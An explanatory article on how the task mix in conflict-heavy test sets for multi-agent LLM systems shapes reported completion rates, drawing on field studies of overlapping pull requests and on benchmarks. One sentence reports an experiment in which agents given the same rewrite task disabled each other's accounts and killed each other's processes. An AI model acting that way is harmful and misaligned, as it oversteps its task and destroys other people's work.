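# Stress-testing multi-agent systems with conflict-heavy task sets, and how the task mix changes the reported completion rate

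## Conflicts between agents, completion rates and the task mix

A multi-agent system is a set of software agents that work in the same environment, each on its own task or on part of a shared one. A large language model now usually drives each agent. The model reads the instructions and the results so far, picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and repeats this with each new result until it reports that the task is finished.

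People run several agents at once mainly to save time. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for one such product, describes a typical arrangement in which a lead agent hands out work, its teammates take tasks from a shared list, and all of them exchange messages through mailboxes. Two teammates may try to take the same task at once, so the software locks files while a teammate claims a task. The teammates also edit the same copy of the code, so Anthropic advises users to assign each teammate its own set of files.

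Agents can share many resources besides code. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test cases about occupied resources, covers database locks, network ports, disk space, GPU memory, calendars, meeting rooms and travel bookings. The agents need not belong to one team or know of each other. Two people can create the same situation by accident if they each start an agent on the same server.

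A conflict occurs when one agent's action on something shared blocks, overwrites or invalidates another agent's work. Agents can share a file without a conflict, for example when one adds a line to a log that another has read but does not rely on.

### Four conflicts over one settings file

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work on a web shop. Its settings file holds the payment server's address and a time limit named "timeout".

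Agent A reads the server's address from the file and begins to write a module that connects to that server. Meanwhile, agent B moves the shop to a new server and changes the address in the file. A then saves a module that calls the old server. This is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same case and points out that both agents behave correctly in isolation. The paper is about concurrency control, the methods databases use to keep simultaneous users from corrupting each other's work.

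Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a conflict between two agents on a live computing cluster in *CoAgent*. One agent had to repair every service that ran a faulty software image. The other had to set up a trial copy of one service with the image that service was running. The second agent read the image's name before the repair, and the first listed the services before the trial copy existed. Both reported success, but the cluster kept a trial copy built on the faulty image. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up on the repaired image.

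In a lost update, A and B might both open the settings file. A raises the time limit, B corrects the address, and each saves the whole file. Whoever saves last overwrites the other's change with the old line, and no error message appears. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced this kind of loss in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own regression test.

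Locks prevent both failures, since an agent that holds the lock on a file keeps the others out until it has finished. But they can also cause deadlock. If agent A has locked the settings file and needs the deployment script, while agent B has locked the script and needs the settings file, each will wait for the other until something outside intervenes. Even without deadlock, locks can slow agents down. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that agents at the software company Cursor held locks too long or never released them, and that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

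Many teams avoid locks by giving each worker its own copy of the code and merging the copies afterwards with a tool such as Git, which compares text. Suppose B renames "timeout" to "timeout_seconds" in its copy and corrects every line that uses the old name, while A adds a new module to its copy that looks up "timeout". The edits touch different lines, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the new module fails the first time it runs.

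The word "conflict" can mislead here, because a "merge conflict" in Git means only that the tool could not combine two texts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) separates these textual conflicts from build conflicts, in which the merged code does not compile or fails automatic checks, and from semantic conflicts, in which the code builds but then misbehaves. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. One agent makes a program keep recently used prices in memory and clear a stored price whenever the existing update function changes it. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each change works alone, but after the merge, a price that is cut from 100 to 80 still shows as 100.

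These kinds of conflict overlap, and the renamed setting is essentially a stale read that was discovered late. Testers can more usefully distinguish them by their effect on the run. A deadlock stalls it, while the other three can end with both agents reporting success.

### Why slow reasoning makes conflicts likelier

Khan divides an agent's step into a read, a generation phase in which the model works out what to do, and a write. Anything that changes between the read and the write can spoil the step. This window lasts milliseconds for an ordinary database operation, but for an agent it lasts as long as the model takes to reason. Yang and colleagues put that at seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for a simple tool call. *JS$^2$* (2026), a work on faster inference for agents, supports this with measurements in which running the model took between 60% of total time, on a web-search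 task, and 99.9%, on coding.

Suppose, as a rough model, that other agents change the settings file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The probability of at least one change within a window of *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is about 1 in 60,000 for a window of ten milliseconds and about 1 in 4 for three minutes of reasoning. Not every change matters to the agent, so these figures overstate the risk of damage. But agents tend to read widely before they act, searching whole code repositories or listing every service on a cluster, and the more they read, the more can go out of date.

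Long reasoning also makes the standard remedies less effective. If an agent locks a file and then reasons for three minutes, any other agent that needs the file has to wait. In ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to conflict, a conventional locking scheme produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. The main alternative lets agents proceed freely, checks for interference at the end and restarts the losing agent. Each restart discards minutes of paid model time, and in the same trials this method was slower than running the agents in sequence.

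### What "adversarially skewed" means

Lyu and colleagues had to write the ten pairs by hand because the two benchmarks they started from, one of office work and one of server maintenance, contained no tasks that competed for the same object. They took five tasks from each benchmark and matched each one with a new task for a second agent, written so that the two would interfere.

Conflict tasks are tasks built or chosen so that agents are likely to conflict. Ordinary tasks come from everyday use, or resemble it, and contain no deliberately arranged conflict. A skewed test set is one in which conflict tasks are deliberately more frequent than in ordinary use. Some people call this "adversarially skewed", where the adversary is the tester who selects the tasks, and no attacker needs to be involved.

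Much work on agent safety concerns hostile input, such as text planted on a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. Xie and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from their own cases, which begin with harmless requests, such as installing a package on a machine whose disk another task has filled. Such requests can still lead to destructive behaviour. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew of the others at the start, and they went on to disable each other's accounts and kill each other's processes.

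### Three questions, three task sets

Testers run agents against each other to find out whether a failure can happen, which of two designs handles it better, or how often it will happen in use. A task set that works well for one of these purposes may be nearly useless for another.

A few constructed tasks are enough to show that a failure can happen, and the more strongly they provoke it the better. Xia and colleagues built tasks around 12 functions of Django, a widely used web framework. In each task, one change altered a function while an agent, unaware of the change, wrote code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. As the researchers state, this result does not show how often such failures happen. On 417 pairs of changes taken from Django's actual history, only 1 run in 834 showed interference. That figure does not measure everyday frequency either, because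 those changes had already passed human review, which had probably removed most of the clashes.

Khan offers a similar caution. Agents acted on out-of-date information in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload, and Khan had engineered the workloads that produced the 1% and 100% figures. He therefore treats the spread as a check on sensitivity and makes no claim about how common the problem is.

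Comparing two designs also requires a conflict-heavy set, with the same tasks for both. If only one ordinary task in a hundred leads to a conflict, a thousand ordinary runs yield about ten that are useful for telling the designs apart. Lyu and colleagues tested ten colliding pairs and found that agents with no coordination ended in an acceptable state in 13% of trials. Agents under the researchers' own scheme, which notifies an agent when something it has read changes, came within about 5% of the result for working in sequence. No one would expect a rate as low as 13% in an ordinary office, but the result is useful for comparing the designs.

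*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) goes further by replacing realistic work with a classic puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with five forks, one between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. When agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash all acted at once without talking, 90% of episodes ended in deadlock. One round of messages before each action only reduced this to 87%, but with three rounds, none of 20 episodes deadlocked. Because the model was the same throughout, the difference came from the rules under which the agents acted. The experiment doesn't measure how much those rules would help a company whose agents rarely compete for anything.

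To estimate how often conflicts between agents cause failures in a deployment, a tester needs either tasks sampled from that deployment or separate results for conflict tasks and ordinary tasks, weighted by each type's share of the tasks in use (reweighting). The failure rates of 41% to 86.7% that Yang and colleagues cite for multi-agent systems cannot provide this estimate because they cover failures of every cause.

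The frequency of conflicts between agents can change abruptly even within one project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler together. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent picked a different one and the work went well. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which amounted to one large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them making progress again with a test method that gave each agent different files to repair.

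Users also affect how often agents conflict. Anthropic recommends a single session or a simpler arrangement instead of an agent team when the work involves edits to the same file, so customers who follow this advice will see fewer conflicts than the product could produce. The number of agents matters too, at least for some models. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, the share of proposed changes that reached the shared code fell steeply for two older models as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

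### The pooled rate

Testers usually report the outcome as a completion rate: the fraction of counted runs that meet the test's definition of a completed task. When a set contains both conflict tasks and ordinary tasks, each group forms a stratum with a rate of its own, and a single figure computed over both is a pooled rate. Write *w* for the conflict share, the fraction of tasks that are conflict tasks. If every task contributes the same number of counted runs, then

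pooled rate = *w* × (conflict rate) + (1 − *w*) × (ordinary rate).

"Conflict rate" here means the completion rate on conflict tasks. It does not mean how often conflicts occur.

A hypothetical system completes 30% of conflict tasks and 95% of ordinary ones. It runs once on each task in two test sets of 2,000 tasks.

| | Conflict share 5% | Conflict share 50% |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Conflict tasks completed | 30 of 100 | 300 of 1,000 |
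| Ordinary tasks completed | 1,805 of 1,900 | 950 of 1,000 |
| All tasks completed | 1,835 of 2,000 | 1,250 of 2,000 |
| Pooled rate | 91.75% | 62.5% |

The pooled rate drops by more than 29 percentage points, although the system handles each kind of task equally well in both columns. The tester's choice of *w* accounts for the entire difference. Even when the conflict share is known, a reader can't work out the system's completion rate on each kind of task from the pooled rate alone. At a share of 50%, a system that completes 45% of conflict tasks and 80% of ordinary ones also scores 62.5%, but it does better than the first system on conflict tasks and fails four times as often on ordinary ones.

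## Measuring how often agents conflict in ordinary use

Whether users of the hypothetical system would see a completion rate closer to 91.75% or 62.5% depends on how much of their work involves conflicts. A test set with a designed mix can't measure that share, as Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own collection of interacting code changes in *BulkPR-Bench*. Measuring it requires counting conflicts in real work, and the result depends heavily on what is counted.

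### Unit, time window and layer

A task counts as a conflict task if it is likely to cause a conflict, even if none occurs in a given run, and tasks in ordinary use must be counted the same way. Suppose 10% of a company's tasks send two agents to the same file, and half of these end in a conflict. If the test's conflict tasks also send two agents to the same file, they should get a weight of 10%. A tester who counts only the conflicts that occurred would give them 5%, half the correct weight.

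The measured frequency of conflict also depends on whether the tester counts pairs of agents, tasks or sessions. Suppose three agents work side by side on one project, and each pair has a 20% chance of conflict, independently of the others. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so its task runs into at least one conflict with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The session contains three pairs, so at least one conflict occurs in 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of sessions. Real conflicts tend to cluster, which would lower the task and session figures, but not below the 20% for pairs. The tester should count conflicts in ordinary use by the same unit as the test, which means pairs if every test task involves two agents, or five-agent sessions if each test run is a session with five agents.

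Running three agents at once is realistic for some programmers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research, eight of whom usually ran three coding agents in parallel. On average, the 14 estimated that 45% of their coding used parallel agents and 49% used a single agent. The researchers had recruited people who already worked with parallel agents, so the 45% is weak evidence about programmers in general. Anyone measuring conflict must also choose whether to report it as a share of parallel tasks or of all tasks. If 36% of parallel tasks meet a conflict and 45% of all tasks run in parallel, the share among all tasks is about 16%.

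Agents can interfere with each other only if their work overlaps in time. An agent that edits shared files directly is at risk of conflict from its first read to its last write. If it works on a separate copy, the risk lasts until someone merges the copy. Using too short a period to measure overlap misses conflicts, and using too long a period adds pairs of tasks that could hardly have affected each other.

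Finally, the tester must choose which layer of conflict to detect. Textual conflicts are by far the quickest to detect. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) reports a median of 0.02 seconds for one trial merge in Git. Finding build conflicts requires compiling the merged code, and finding semantic conflicts requires a test that exercises the combined behaviour. The two large field studies below measure only textual conflicts.

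### Overlapping pull requests on GitHub

The most direct field measurement comes from GitHub, a site that hosts code projects, called repositories. An agent that finishes a change there usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch of the code into the project. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* covers 33,596 requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. At least two of these requests were open at the same time in 1,129 of the repositories (40.2%), and 79.4% of all the requests overlapped with another.

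When the researchers also extended each request's open period by seven days at both ends, the share of repositories with overlap rose only to 53.4%, but the number of overlapping pairs went from 580,913 to 11.9 million. A frequency per pair therefore means little unless the window is also reported. Even without the extension, overlap only approximates agents working at the same time, because an agent has written most of its change before it opens the request, which may then wait days for a reviewer. A request that nobody ever closes overlaps with every later one until the data end.

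To find out how many overlapping pairs would conflict, the researchers sampled 747 of them and used a program to merge each pair. Git compares both branches with the latest version they share and reports a conflict if, for example, both rewrote the same lines or one deleted a file that the other edited. One stratum of the sample had 625 pairs in which the same product wrote both requests, usually in separate runs. The other had 122 cross-agent pairs, such as one request from Cursor and one from OpenAI's Codex. Git could not test 31 pairs, mostly because someone had deleted a branch.

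| | Pairs tested | Pairs in conflict | Share in conflict | Share of all overlapping pairs |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Same agent | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 99.5% |
| Cross-agent | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 0.5% |
| Both together | 716 | 167 | 23.3% | 100% |

Only 122 repositories had any cross-agent overlap, and the researchers took a pair from every one of them to have enough to study. As a result, cross-agent pairs make up 16% of the tested sample but 0.5% of the overlapping pairs on GitHub. Anyone who pools the sample and reports 23.3% carries that choice into the result. With the shares found on GitHub as weights, the figure becomes

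0.005 × 41.7% + 0.995 × 19.8% ≈ 19.9%.

The correction is small here because the over-sampled stratum makes up a sixth of the sample, and agents conflict only about twice as often in it as in the other stratum. In a test set where half the tasks are conflict tasks, the same correction can change the result by tens of percentage points.

The 19.9% figure describes something closer to a typical repository with overlapping requests, not the chance that a randomly chosen overlapping pair conflicts. Within each stratum, the researchers drew one pair per repository so that a few very busy projects would not dominate. But ten repositories hold 91.4% of all overlapping pairs, and the sample contains only a handful of pairs from them. Suppose pairs elsewhere conflict 19.9% of the time. If pairs in the ten busy repositories conflict 5% of the time, the rate over all pairs is 6.3%, and if they conflict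 40% of the time, it is 38.3%. The published figure may therefore be a poor guide for a company with one large, busy code base.

Multiplying 79.4% by 19.9% would give the share of requests that meet a conflict, about 16%, only if each overlapping request overlapped with exactly one other. On average, an overlapping request belongs to about 44 overlapping pairs, though the busy repositories account for most of that average.

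### What the merges detected

Part of the gap between 19.8% and 41.7% came from the repositories, since those that attract several products seem to be more prone to conflict anyway. In their follow-up, the same three researchers compared pairs within the 60 repositories that had a tested pair of each kind, and the gap shrank. In these, 28.3% of the same-agent pairs and 43.3% of the cross-agent pairs conflicted, a difference that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.078). Subramanian and colleagues now explicitly decline to claim that mixing agents from different companies causes more conflicts.

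Their follow-up also makes it less certain that the original figures are lower bounds. Build and semantic conflicts would add to the textual ones, but some of the textual conflicts may not be conflicts between the two agents. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the agents had not changed any of the same files.

This can happen when one branch is older than the other. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's version of a project and agent B from Friday's. B's branch then contains everything merged during the week. When Git compares the branches, it compares all of those changes with A's work, including changes to files that B never touched. To check this explanation, the researchers tried to rebuild the 79 pairs with only the two agents' own changes on a common starting version. They rebuilt 48, all of which merged cleanly. They could not rebuild the other 31, so the explanation remains untested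 for those pairs.

Excluding those 48 pairs lowers the pooled share from 23.3% to 16.6%, and excluding all 79 lowers it to 12.3%. These figures may be too low, because agents could also have made some of the week's other changes. A textual count misses some conflicts between agents and includes some that have little to do with the second agent, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

Counting pairs that edit the same file would work worse, because it would miss the 79 pairs just described and flag many harmless ones. Subramanian and colleagues found a shared file in 7.4% of 577,045 overlapping pairs, but a third of these shared only configuration files, documentation and the like. Among 5,936 pairs that shared source files and that the projects had eventually accepted, only 21.1% conflicted in a trial merge.

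### Conflicts with the base branch

In a larger study, *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found a higher rate. They simulated merging each of 107,026 agent-written requests with its base branch, the main version of the project that the request was meant to join, and found textual conflicts in 29,609 of them (27.67%). These conflicts can be with anyone's work, including a human programmer's.

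Ogenrwot and Businge count a request if it conflicts with its base, even if no other agent has ever worked on the project. For example, they would count an agent's request from Monday if a human colleague changed the same lines in the main version on Tuesday. But if two agents open requests that change the same line in different ways while the main version stays the same, neither request would count. Each merges cleanly with its base, although a trial merge of the two requests with each other fails. If the project accepts the first request, the second begins to conflict with the base.

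The 27.67% figure helps a maintainer estimate how many unmerged agent requests would need repair before they could be merged. The pairwise figure, despite its flaws, is a better starting point for estimating how often agents conflict with each other. The difference between 27.67% and 19.9% doesn't show that conflicts became more common or that either study made a mistake.

The larger study also has more missing data. Ogenrwot and Businge began with 142,652 requests and could not simulate 35,626 of them, about 25%, because commits had disappeared or repositories were no longer accessible. If none of those requests conflicted, the share of requests that conflict would be 20.8%, and if all of them did, 45.7%. The pairwise study is missing only 31 of 747 pairs, so under the same two assumptions its pooled figure would range from 22.4% to 26.5%. Ogenrwot and Businge's published totals for clean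 and conflicting requests add up to 105,533, which leaves 1,493 simulated requests without a reported outcome. If those are excluded, the share would be 28.1%.

The requests that the researchers deliberately excluded probably matter more. They kept only requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, since the conflicts a request had before it merged are no longer visible. This removed about 85% of the 932,791 requests in the source data. Because requests that merged easily are missing, the share of all agent requests with conflicts is probably well below 27.67%. It is hard to say how far below, because some merged requests will have had conflicts that a programmer resolved.

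The figure also depends on which agents wrote the requests and how large the changes were. Of the tested requests, 15.2% of those from GitHub's Copilot conflicted, compared with 31.9% of those from Codex, which wrote 69% of the total. If all five agents in the study had equal weight, the overall rate would be 23.1%. About 10% of the smallest requests, with a median of two changed lines, conflicted, compared with nearly 30% of those in the group with a median of 25 lines. Agents used mostly for small corrections should therefore conflict less often than the average.

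### Why shares of failures are not conflict frequencies

Failure analyses report the share of failures that researchers attribute to poor coordination between agents, which doesn't measure how often agents conflict. Yang and colleagues cite two such figures, 67.1% from the benchmark *Silo-Bench* and 36.9% from MAST, a classification of failures, as evidence that concurrency causes a substantial part of all failures.

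In the test set with a conflict share of 5%, the hypothetical system from the previous section failed 70 conflict tasks and 95 ordinary ones, so 42% of its failures came from conflict tasks. Mistaking that 42% for the conflict share would overstate it by a factor of more than eight. Counting failures also misses the conflicts that the agents resolved.

The failure categories in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) don't measure conflict between agents either. In its tasks, each agent holds one part of a data set, and the group has to compute something about the whole set, such as its largest number. "Premature submission" means that an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. "Consensus failure" means that the agents gave different answers, even if no agent blocked or overwrote another's work. In one run, 49 agents submitted 619 and one submitted 631, which counts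 as a consensus failure.

Yang and colleagues apparently reached 67.1% by adding the 37.2% for premature submission to the 29.9% for consensus failure, but these are percentages of all runs, including successful ones. Liu and colleagues report 112 runs with premature submission, 90 with consensus failure and 153 successes, which implies a total of about 301. Since 67 runs had both problems, 135 runs had at least one, or 45% of the total. If all 135 failed, they make up about 91% of the failures, so the correct share is higher than 67.1%. This share still covers only failed runs, on tasks that no agent could solve alone.

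*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, and its current version draws on 1,642 records of runs. The often-quoted 36.9% for "inter-agent misalignment" dates from an earlier version, and the six types of failure under that heading now add up to about 32%. The largest, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which could also occur in an agent working alone. Cemri and colleagues define none of the six as a clash over a shared resource.

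Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that better concurrency control would prevent some of these failures. An agent that answers too early might have waited if the software had required it to. This argument is about how to prevent failures rather than how often agents conflict, and they call for new benchmarks to measure that frequency.

A parallel team can also fail without any conflict. In one run from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, an agent had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line program. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and gave each its own source files. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Time ran out before it could fill the gaps or test the result, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Li and colleagues classify problems with shared state and merging separately from problems with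 planning and supervision. But their 2,124 runs used benchmark tasks, so even a count of the shared-state and merging problems would not show how often agents conflict in everyday work.

### Counting conflicts in a particular deployment

All of these field figures come from coding, and the pairwise ones come from public projects and agents from mid-2025 or earlier. A company whose agents book meeting rooms or repair servers has little reason to use them. It can instead count conflicts in its own logs, if they record which agent read or changed which object, when, and which version of the object it was.

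Suppose two agents look up the same meeting room and both find it free. A minute later the first agent books it, which changes the room's calendar from version 7 to version 8. When the second agent tries to book, the log records that it is still using version 7. The tester can search automatically for this pattern, for overwritten changes and for long waits for a lock. Searching only for error messages would miss overwritten changes, which don't produce any. The search will also flag harmless cases, such as a change to an entry that the second agent didn't need, so someone should check a sample by hand.

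That search finds conflicts that happened or nearly happened. If the test set defines conflict tasks by the opportunity for conflict, the tester should instead count tasks in which two agents used the same object within the chosen window and at least one of them changed it.

If agents conflict in about 1% of tasks, a tester needs roughly 1,500 independently sampled tasks to estimate that share to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. Tasks from the same afternoon on the same project are not independent, so a sample that includes them must be larger. The sample should also span the different phases of the work, since conflict rates can differ between phases as sharply as they did in Carlini's compiler project.

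Precautions that teams already take also lower the count. Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed put considerable effort into dividing up work and isolating their agents to avoid conflicts. Logs from such a team would show a low conflict share, but that share would rise if the team dropped those precautions and let its agents edit the same files.

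## Building tasks that make agents conflict

A tester who wants conflicts can reverse those precautions by adding agents, giving them fewer things to work on, and starting them all at once. A simple probability calculation shows how much each change increases conflicts, and why a test set can easily contain many times more of them than ordinary use.

### What raises the chance of conflict

Conflicts occur between pairs of agents, and *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair conflicts with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

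P(at least one conflict) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*(*n*−1)/2).

On GitHub, 19.8% of same-agent pairs failed a trial merge. If each pair of agents conflicts independently at that rate, the chance of at least one conflict is 20% for two agents, 73% for four and 99.8% for eight.

When conflicts cluster in a few sessions, these chances fall, but the expected number of conflicting pairs per session is still *p* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or about 1.2 for four agents. In the most concentrated case, all six pairs conflict in 19.8% of sessions and none conflict in the rest, so the chance of at least one conflict is about 20% instead of 73%.

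The tester can also control what the agents work on. Suppose two agents each pick one of *m* files, and each picks file *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. They pick the same file with probability

*q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₘ².

With ten equally likely files, the chance that two agents pick the same one is 10 × 0.1² = 10%. If popularity falls as 1/rank, so that the second file gets half as many picks as the first and the third gets a third as many, the chance is 18%. If one file draws 90% of the picks and the other nine share the rest, it is 81%, almost all of it from the popular file. Skew matters even more in larger projects. With 100 files, the chance is 1% if all are equally likely, but 6% if popularity falls as 1/rank.

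This method comes from database testing. *Benchmarking Cloud Serving Systems with YCSB* (Cooper, Silberstein and colleagues, 2010) described a tool that sends a database a stream of reads and writes and lets the tester choose how unevenly they fall on the records. The uniform setting makes every record equally likely to be used, while the Zipfian setting makes a few records extremely popular and most rarely touched. The algorithm behind the Zipfian setting was older, but the tool made it a common way to vary contention, which is how much operations compete for the same records.

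Later work usually calls the steepness of the skew θ. The record of rank *r* gets a share of the traffic proportional to 1/*r*^θ, so θ = 0 makes all records equally popular and θ = 1 gives the 1/rank case above. In the experiments in *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* (2021), the busiest tenth of the records received about 40% of the traffic at θ = 0.6 and about 60% at θ = 0.8.

The choice of θ can decide which design performs best. *Improving High Contention OLTP Performance via Transaction Scheduling* (2018) compares a scheduler called Strife with conventional methods. Two of those methods performed about 50% better than Strife at low skew, but Strife outperformed them all by a factor of five at high skew.

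Some skew is realistic because real traffic is rarely uniform. A published skew setting is useful only if its definition is published too. *The Missing Dimensions in Geo-Distributed Database Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers use "HOT" for the number of popular records, while others use it for the reciprocal of that number, so a higher value means less contention in the first case and more in the second.

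The mix of reads and writes also affects how often agents conflict, because two agents that only read the same file don't conflict. In one standard YCSB workload, half the operations are updates, so two operations on the same record include at least one update 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). In another, only 5% are updates, and the figure drops to about 10%.

Agents are also more likely to conflict when they read more files. If one agent changes two randomly chosen files in a 100-file project, the chance that a second agent relies on at least one of them is 19% when it relies on ten files and 75% when it relies on 50. Lyu and colleagues attribute the deadlocks in their locking trials to such broad reading. Each agent locked much of the system for reading at the start, and then neither could get permission to change something the other had read.

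Long tasks and simultaneous starts make the agents' work overlap for longer, while faster inference shortens the overlap, as Yang and colleagues point out. The same task set may therefore cause fewer conflicts when the model runs on faster hardware.

### Writing a clashing partner for an existing task

Lyu and colleagues built conflicts by hand in ten pairs of tasks. Half of the original tasks came from WorkBench, a simulated office with calendars, email and customer records, and half from AIOpsLab, where an agent repairs faults on a running server cluster.

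The researchers needed a clashing partner for each task and a rule for judging the outcome. Two agents can finish a pair of tasks in either order, and each order can leave a different but valid result. The researchers therefore wrote down the conditions the final state had to meet, and a trial passed only if its result matched one the agents could have produced by working one after the other. They ran each pair ten times under each coordination method, so the 13% pass rate for uncoordinated agents comes from 100 trials.

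The case of the faulty software image shows why so few trials passed. The trial copy was a canary release, which takes a small share of live traffic before a wider update. In the run below, agent A was repairing the services while agent B was copying one of them, "geo".

| Time (seconds) | Action |
|--:|:--|
| 0 | A lists the services and finds three with the faulty image, including geo |
| 4.5 | B reads the name of geo's image, which is still the faulty one |
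| 6.1 | B creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services on its list |

This pair goes wrong under most timings. Agent A lists and then repairs, while agent B reads and then creates, so the four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the canary ends up with the correct image. In the other four, A makes its list before the canary exists and B reads the name before the repair, so the agents can avoid the failure only if one of them checks again and acts on what it finds. A did run a final check that showed the canary, but it judged the canary to be outside its assignment.

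The same pair also shows how coordination affects running time. The agents took 50.2 seconds in sequence and 31.8 seconds in parallel without coordination, but the parallel run produced the wrong result. With locks, they deadlocked, and the run took 53.1 seconds because B had to start again. Under the researchers' own scheme, B received a notice that geo's image had changed, corrected that one setting and kept the rest of its work. That run took 32.8 seconds and produced the correct result.

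Hand-written task pairs make the cause of a failure unusually clear, but the 100 trials per method cover only ten situations, and repeating them would reveal little about other situations. All these trials used two agents and one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The people who wrote the pairs also designed one of the methods being tested, and they included only pairs that could cause a conflict.

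Pairs like these also produce a conflict only if both agents are working at the right moment. *ClashBench* (Xie et al.) avoids this problem by having one task already occupy the resource when the agent under test needs it.

### Drawing pairs from a pool of related features

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger set by writing features that belong to the same part of a program. They began with 34 changes that human programmers had made to 12 open-source projects. Around each change they wrote other features that a team might plausibly want at the same time, forming pools with 199 features in all. Every pair within a pool became a task, for a total of 652.

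To make sure the tasks were solvable, the researchers wrote a joint solution for each pool that passed the tests for all its features. They also wrote a separate reference solution for each feature. In 77.3% of the pairs, the two reference solutions conflicted.

Khatua and colleagues describe the *CooperBench* tasks as "not adversarial". The features are compatible, and nobody wrote contradictory instructions to trap the agents. But potential for conflict was one of their three design requirements, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes the tasks as chosen specifically for it. *CooperBench* is therefore a skewed test set, even though each task is reasonable. Its 77.3% conflict rate is about four times the 19.8% found for same-agent pairs on GitHub, although it measures conflicts between reference solutions rather than between agents' own changes.

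Making a task from every pair also gives large pools more weight. A pool of four features yields six tasks, while a pool of twelve yields 66. As a result, two Python projects, Click and Jinja, supply 29% of the features but 38% of the tasks.

In each run, two agents each built one feature in their own copy of the code and could message each other at any time. The test software then merged their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, the researchers also had a single agent build both features.

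The results from early 2026 are as follows, with percentages calculated from the published counts of successes.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative drop |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

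Khatua and colleagues summarise the completion rate for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as about 25%, roughly half the rate of a single agent, though the counts show somewhat smaller drops from the single-agent rate. These models are now old, and researchers have since tested newer ones on the benchmark and drawn a balanced sample from its tasks.

Tasks designed to make agents conflict don't always do so. The agents' changes conflicted in 29.4% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first message, and in 51.5% of runs when none did. But messages had no significant effect on the success rate. Agents that agreed on who would edit which lines could still make incompatible decisions about what the code should do.

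In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks from three feature pools, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than average, since two agents succeeded more than twice as often as on the full set. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so the results can't come from running each team size once on the same 46 tasks.

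Conflict may not explain all of the fall. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, there is also more work that can go wrong. If each agent succeeds or fails independently, a rate of 68.6% for two agents implies 83% for each agent, 57% for three together and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, so adding agents reduced completion more than the extra work alone would explain. If instead every pair of agents had an independent 68.6% chance of working out, the rates would be 32% for three agents and 10% for four. The measured rates lie between those of the two models, as one would expect if conflicts did reduce completion but tended to cluster.

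*CooperBench* leaves out conflicts over a live shared resource. Because each agent has its own copy of the code, neither can lock the other out or overwrite a file while the other is using it. The features are also small, averaging 52 changed lines in the reference solutions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about agents that spend hours on large changes.

### Adding agents while the work stays the same

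In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) varied the number of agents from 2 to 32 while keeping the size of the task pool fixed. The experiment tested grite, a tool that stores agents' task records in a Git repository so that the agents can coordinate through them. The agents were scripts that repeatedly picked a task and marked it as finished, without using a language model.

If the pool of tasks is fixed, conflict rises steeply as agents are added. When *n* agents each pick from 40 equally likely tasks, the chance that a given agent picks the same task as at least one other is 1 − (39/40)^(*n*−1), or 2.5% with two agents and 54% with 32. If the pool grew in proportion to the agents, to 640 tasks, the chance with 32 agents would be under 5%. A chart of failures against the number of agents is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how the number of tasks changed.

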